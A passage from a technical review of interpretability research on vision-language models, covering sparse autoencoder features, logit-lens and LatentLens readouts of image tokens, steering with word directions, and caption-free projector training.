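Zhang and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 131,072 features on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. That is too many features for people to inspect by hand, so they used a 72-billion-parameter VLM to interpret them. For each feature, they found the five images that activated it most, blacked out the patches where it was inactive, and asked the larger model what the visible parts had in common.

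To check these labels, a segmentation model marked the part of each image that the label described. The average overlap between this part and the feature's active area was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for random images. Overlap was highest for materials (0.39) and lowest for colours (0.10). Human experts also checked 60 examples and gave an average score of 0.75 for consistency between label and image.

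In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) rechecked the first 5,000 features of this SAE. They counted an image label as valid if CLIP ranked it among the five best matches for the images used to generate it. 31 per cent of the earlier labels passed, compared with 79 per cent of their own. Their method also gave the labelling model the question and answer that accompanied each image.

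The improvement is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Lanza and colleagues produced fewer image labels, which makes the top five easier to reach. When they instead compared the images with broad categories such as "object" and "texture", the average CLIP-based scores were almost the same, at 20.8 for the old labels and 22.0 for the new.

They classified 2,291 of the 5,000 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. The multimodal count depends heavily on how similar a feature's image and text labels must be. Of the 249 features with both labels, 223 counted as multimodal at a similarity threshold of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. A rise across layers under one fixed criterion, as in the ratings for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, is therefore easier to interpret than the percentage at any one layer.

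Another method compares the features most active for a class in images with those most active for the same class in text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports exploratory tests on LLaVA-1.5 in which the top 1 per cent of features overlapped for most of the ImageNet classes examined.

A good label doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Zhang and colleagues set 100 object features to high values while the model described a plain white image, and only 11 changed the description. In one of their selected examples, strengthening a "happy" feature made the model express happiness when asked about its feelings, but such examples don't show how often these edits work.

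The low success rate may partly reflect the late layer, although Zhang and colleagues edited text tokens as well as image tokens. A single feature may also be too small a part of an object's representation. The successful class edits in LLaVA-NeXT 7B combined about 20 features.

### Whether another training run finds the same features

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. In one test on the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, the SAEs shared only 30 per cent of their features. SAEs with the sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which favours the design that Rajaram and colleagues used over that of Zhang and colleagues.

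Two SAEs can capture the same structure with different features. Language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. One SAE could cover the plane of that circle with three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both could reconstruct every point in the plane, but no feature in one would match a feature in the other.

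Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this kind of explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Unstable features often reflected a low-dimensional space that reappeared in other runs, although the SAEs divided it differently. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface details.

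If image features behave the same way, the 20 features that rebuild "pizza minus hen" could change from one run to the next while their sum stays about the same. The sum would then be better evidence about the model than the list of features. Training a second SAE on the same activations and rebuilding the same steering vectors would test this.

### SAE features compared with plain probes

A classifier can also use SAE features as its input instead of the original activations. If one feature already represents "yellow", the classifier needs few examples to learn which feature to use. But the classifier can't use any information that the SAE failed to encode.

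*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares SAE-based probes with plain ones across many text classification datasets and finds no consistent advantage for the SAE-based probes.

SAEs have little room to improve on plain probes for ImageNet classes, where labels are plentiful and accuracy is already high. Colour would be a better test. Plain probes trained on few examples decoded it poorly in Qwen3-VL-4B, apparently because object identity dominated the image tokens. If an SAE has separate colour features, a classifier trained on its features should do better with the same images. If the classifier does no better, the SAE has probably mixed colour with object identity too, or failed to encode colour well.

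## Whether image concepts use the same directions as words

LLaVA uses a projector to connect CLIP to Vicuna, which had already learned about hens from text. The projector might map a photograph of a hen to the directions Vicuna already uses for the word "hen". Alternatively, image tokens might represent hens along different directions, which later layers convert into word directions when the model has to name the bird.

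If image concepts use the same directions as words, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors made from text should also work on images. Otherwise, researchers have to build new ones from images.

### Connecting images to a frozen language model

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected image encoders to GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters, through a single linear layer. They trained only this layer, on image captioning. Their hypothesis was that the two networks represent concepts in the same way up to a linear transformation. If the encoder represents concept $c$ as $x_c$ and the language model represents it as $y_c$, one matrix $P$ should then satisfy

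$$P x_c \approx y_c$$

for hens, pizzas and everything else at once.

Good captions from such a model wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because the vectors the matrix produces can make GPT-J write the right words without resembling the vectors for those words. Neo and colleagues cite this work for the observation that the projected vectors have no clear meaning when decoded through the vocabulary.

In 2023, Schwettmann, later a co-author of *Line of Sight*, and other colleagues found neurons in a text-only language model that turn image content into words. The structure of a feed-forward network makes this possible, because each neuron reads one direction and writes another:

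$$m(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. If $k_i$ has a large dot product with image activations for hens, and $v_i$ raises the score of the word "hen", neuron $i$ converts the image direction into the word direction. The two directions can then differ even though the model names the bird correctly.

### Three ways to read an image token as words

The logit lens treats an image token as if the model were about to produce a word from it. It ranks each word $v$ by the score $u_v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the residual stream at one image position and layer, and $u_v$ is the word's row in the output vocabulary matrix. Neo and colleagues applied this method to VLMs, as did Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*.

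Neo and colleagues used 170 photographs with large objects and checked whether the top word at each of an object's patches was the object's name. In LLaVA-1.5, the name was the top word at an average of 23.7 per cent of patches, measured at the best layer for each photograph. That layer averaged 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was only 6.5 per cent, at an average layer of 25.1 out of 29. Both shares are higher than they would be at any fixed layer, because the best layer was chosen separately for each photograph. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) also finds that object and attribute words appear at different depths for different objects.

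The logit lens can't show whether a word's meaning came from the projector or from the backbone. To separate the two, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between image tokens and each word's input embedding.

At the input, about 2 per cent of the tokens inside an object's bounding box matched its label. The share rose to about 10 per cent after layer 7 and then levelled off.

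Both methods compare image tokens with isolated vocabulary entries. *LatentLens* instead compares them with activations of words in context. It runs almost 3 million image captions through the language model and stores activations from eight layers. For each image token, it finds the five stored activations, from any of those layers, with the highest cosine similarity. For a patch of a clock tower, the closest match might be "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower.

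The LatentLens paper compares all three methods on nine combinations of three language models and three image encoders, training only the projectors. GPT-5 looked at a marked region of each image and judged whether any of the five closest words fit it. The table gives the percentage of image tokens that counted as interpretable.

| Language model | Input embeddings | Logit lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
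| OLMo-7B | 34–62 | Under 25 in early layers, 60–80 in late ones | Mostly 60–85, about 53 at the last layer in some versions |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–50 | Under 25 in early layers, much higher later only with CLIP | Mostly 60–85 |
| Qwen2-7B | Under 20 | Under 25 in early layers, much higher later except with SigLIP | Mostly 60–85 |

When six existing VLMs were included, the averages were 32 per cent for input embeddings, 24 per cent for the logit lens and 68 per cent for LatentLens. Although the image encoder DINOv2 was trained without text, its tokens were also consistently interpretable. Models that used it wrote worse captions, scoring an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for models that used CLIP or SigLIP.

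The results for existing VLMs don't support the abstract's claim that most image tokens are interpretable in every model and at every layer. The average share of tokens interpretable with LatentLens was 86 per cent for Molmo-7B-D and between 55 and 62 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33 to 35 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

### Why the readouts give different answers

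Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Comparing tokens with input embeddings gave 2 per cent at the input in Fan and colleagues' test and 32 per cent on average in the LatentLens comparison. Fan and colleagues accepted only the object's annotated label, while GPT-5, which scored the LatentLens comparison, could accept any of five words, including words for related ideas or for things elsewhere in the image.

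LatentLens also draws on words from captions, which are more likely to fit a photograph by chance than the entries in a model's vocabulary, many of which are word fragments or punctuation marks. If each word had a 10 per cent chance of fitting, at least one of five independent words would fit 41 per cent of the time. Judging the same words against a different photograph would show how much of the 68 per cent is due to chance.

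The logit lens also relies on the output matrix, which serves to predict the next word, so its output may not describe what a patch shows. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) nevertheless interprets this output as the visual content of the patch as the model perceives it. In one LatentLens example, an image contained the written word "couch". For that patch, LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato", presumably because "potato" often follows "couch".

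A component that many image tokens share can also hide the object's name. If $c$ is this component, a word's score is

$$u_v \cdot h = u_v \cdot c + u_v \cdot (h-c).$$

The first term is the same for every patch. If it strongly favours commas, a comma may be the top word even when the second term favours "bench". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) gives examples of this in layers 26–28, where image patches decoded as punctuation, articles and prepositions. After a component common to text was removed, the top words included "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

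Some image tokens may have little content to read. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of the image tokens entering the language model are nearly the same for every image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the largest group of these tokens slightly raised the average benchmark score, from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. However, *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (2026) finds that Fan and colleagues' method of sorting tokens misclassifies many. It also reports that image tokens can be so similar to each other that it is hard to tell which are closest to text.

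A word decoded from an image token doesn't necessarily affect the model's answer. Using the logit lens, Neo and colleagues found numbers at background patches of a photograph of apples, possibly a count of the fruit. Ablating those image tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared. They suspect that the language model's own processing produced the numbers.

Vocabulary readouts can also miss a concept that is present. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, studied unified models, which generate both text and images. They asked questions such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on, took the activation at "animal", and inserted it into a prompt for the model's own image generator. In five models, the generator drew the unnamed object, here an elephant, for at least two thirds of the questions. The logit lens and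 two related text readouts placed the object's name among their top ten words for at most four questions per model. The activations came from text tokens, and the generators had learned to draw from text, so the result doesn't show that image tokens use the same directions.

### Steering image tokens with word directions

To test whether LLaVA-NeXT uses word directions at image tokens, Rajaram and colleagues built steering vectors from class names. For one kind, they subtracted one name's output-vocabulary vector from the other's and normalised the result. For the other, they ran the names through the language model as text and used the activations from the layer they wanted to steer. Neither kind worked better than a random vector, and both were far less effective than differences between image activations.

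This is compatible with the readouts, because an image token can lie closest to the right word while the model responds mainly to another part of the activation. Suppose the word vectors for "hen" and "pizza" are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the average image activations for the two classes are $(1,0,5)$ and $(0,1,-5)$. Of the two word vectors, the right one has the larger dot product with each average activation. Steering from "hen" to "pizza" means adding $(-1,1,-10)$ if we use the image activations, but $(-1,1,0)$ if we use the word vectors, and these directions are 82 degrees apart. If later layers rely mainly on the third coordinate, adding the word-vector difference will have almost no effect.

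De Senneville and colleagues found that image concepts were partly aligned with word embeddings. They averaged the image tokens covering an object at the input of Qwen3-VL-4B and picked the closest of four word embeddings. This identified the right object name 61.4 per cent of the time and the right colour 51.7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Their Jacobian-based method, DaP, was more accurate on object names and on all four kinds of attribute.

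DaP's directions also start from output-vocabulary vectors, and they usually changed the colour that the model named. Output-vocabulary vectors therefore help to find effective image directions when the method accounts for the processing in between.

This doesn't prove that images and words use separate directions. A word's activation changes between the input and the output, so its output vector may be a poor direction for steering text in early layers too. The steering vectors that Rajaram and colleagues built from text activations are a fairer comparison because they come from the same layer as the image tokens.

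Edits meant to remove hallucinated objects also test text-derived directions. *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (2026) reports that such edits shift the model's word probabilities but often don't change whether the true or the hallucinated word is more probable. Neo and colleagues, however, credit Jiang and colleagues with a logit-lens method that reduces hallucinations. An edit may be enough to suppress an object that the model only weakly predicts but not to replace one that is clearly visible.

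### Where image activations begin to fit text features

SAEs trained on text can be used to compare images with language without relying on single words. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a 26-layer language model, through a linear adapter. They trained only the adapter, so existing SAEs for Gemma still described the language model's features correctly.

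At each layer, Venhoff and colleagues measured how well the text-trained sparse autoencoder rebuilt the image tokens and what fraction of its features were active. They also took the three features that responded most strongly to an image, leaving out very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' descriptions matched something in the picture. All three measures converged at around layer 18. They conclude that image representations fully map onto the language model's features at that layer but don't fit them in earlier ones.

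The reconstruction error is weaker evidence than the descriptions about whether image concepts use the same directions as words, because its formula doesn't adjust for the length of the activation. If an SAE's error is 10 per cent of an activation's length, the squared error is 100 for an activation of length 100 but only 1 for one of length 10. Image tokens are typically much longer vectors than text tokens, so a large error may partly reflect their length. The description test doesn't have this problem, but it counts an image as a match when just one of three features fits, so it doesn't show that most image tokens use text features.

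The model was also less accurate than LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, with 39.6 per cent of its answers correct compared with 62.0 per cent. Fine-tuning the language model might move the point where images and text begin to match.

### Comparing the right layers

LatentLens finds interpretable image tokens even at the input of a frozen language model, which seems to contradict Venhoff and colleagues. But LatentLens compares each token with text activations from several layers, while Venhoff and colleagues tested each layer's image tokens only with that layer's SAE.

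This difference matters because image tokens at the input often most resemble text activations from the middle layers. With OLMo-7B and SigLIP, most of the closest matches came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, whichever layer the image token came from. Image tokens change little with depth, so the match within a layer may improve mainly because text activations come to resemble them.

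One could test what causes the early mismatch by applying Gemma's layer-18 SAE to image tokens from the first few layers. If the SAE already finds matching features there, the mismatch is mostly due to the text representations. If it doesn't, the backbone must change the image tokens before they match the SAE's features.

A small change to an image token can alter its top word under the logit lens, so the lens's success in late layers doesn't necessarily mean that image tokens change a great deal. If an image token has a length of 100 and the layers add a perpendicular vector of length 10, the cosine similarity with the original is still 0.995. But if the original gave "hen" and "pizza" nearly equal scores, the added vector could change which one scores higher.

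An experiment by Fan and colleagues also suggests that image tokens suit the middle layers better than the first ones. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which image tokens skipped the early layers. The average benchmark score was 53.3 when image tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the original model. The gain at layer 5 is small, but the early layers evidently don't have to make image tokens more word-like before the model can use them.

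Rajaram and colleagues may have used text activations from the wrong layer to make their steering vectors. They took them from the same layer as the image tokens, but if LLaVA-NeXT behaves like the models in LatentLens, its early image tokens are closer to text from later layers. Steering is most effective in early layers, where text from the same layer matches image tokens least well. In late layers the match is better, but editing image tokens has little effect, whichever direction is used.

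A better test would take text activations from layers 8–16 and add the differences between them to image tokens in an early layer. It should use many captions per class, because the activation for a single class name may depend heavily on spelling or lack of context. If these vectors steered the model almost as well as image-derived ones, the model would be using much the same directions for images and words. LatentLens can't answer this question by itself because, as the paper acknowledges, it didn't test whether its interpretations affect what the model does.

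Wu and colleagues proposed a broader explanation in 2024, the semantic hub hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model maps inputs with similar meanings to similar activations in its middle layers, whether they are in English, another language or images. The shared space tends to reflect the language that dominated training. Neo and colleagues mention that Wu and colleagues saw similar logit lens patterns for images and sound.

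This hypothesis fits the middle-layer matches in LatentLens and the rising share of SAE features in LLaVA-NeXT that respond to both images and text. The role of the dominant language is less clear. In a photograph of a switch, Neo and colleagues found Chinese and Korean tokens for "year" and "month" where one might expect English. The hypothesis doesn't require early image tokens to use word directions, so the failed steering at those tokens doesn't count against it.

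### Whether the projector has to match images to words

In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 to 20 per cent of the usual 558,000 image-caption pairs gave most of the benefit of the first training stage. They then replaced this stage with PORTAL, which calculates a projector without captions. These results raise the question of how much word-by-word matching a VLM needs at the start of training.

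PORTAL finds the directions along which image features vary most and pairs them, in order, with the directions along which word embeddings vary most:

$$W_1 = V_t\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right)V_s^\top$$

The columns of $V_s$ and $V_t$ are the main directions of variation for images and words, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ measure the spread along them. A constant offset then matches the averages. If images vary most between indoor and outdoor scenes, and words vary most between common and rare ones, PORTAL maps the first contrast onto the second. The calculation does not ensure that pictures of hens end up near the word "hen".

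After the usual joint training of the whole model, PORTAL outperformed the standard procedure in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model. In the other four, it averaged 98 per cent of the standard procedure's score. Its main weakness was reading text in images. A model can therefore perform well on most of the benchmarks without an initial match between image concepts and their words, provided that it can adapt afterwards. The result doesn't show whether joint training creates such a match.

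Gröger and colleagues also tried matching the statistics of text activations from deeper layers, but input embeddings remained the best target. This is consistent with the resemblance between image tokens and middle-layer text, because PORTAL matches only the overall distribution and joint training can change where individual concepts lie.

They argue that many different projectors work equally well, since averaging the weights of two projectors trained on different datasets doesn't reduce performance. Those projectors started from the same random weights. When the starting weights differed, averaging reduced a caption-quality score from about 80 to 0.7. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so averaging can fail even if both projectors map an image concept to the same direction. Comparing the two projectors' outputs for the same photographs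 would show whether training consistently maps an image concept to the same direction in the language model.
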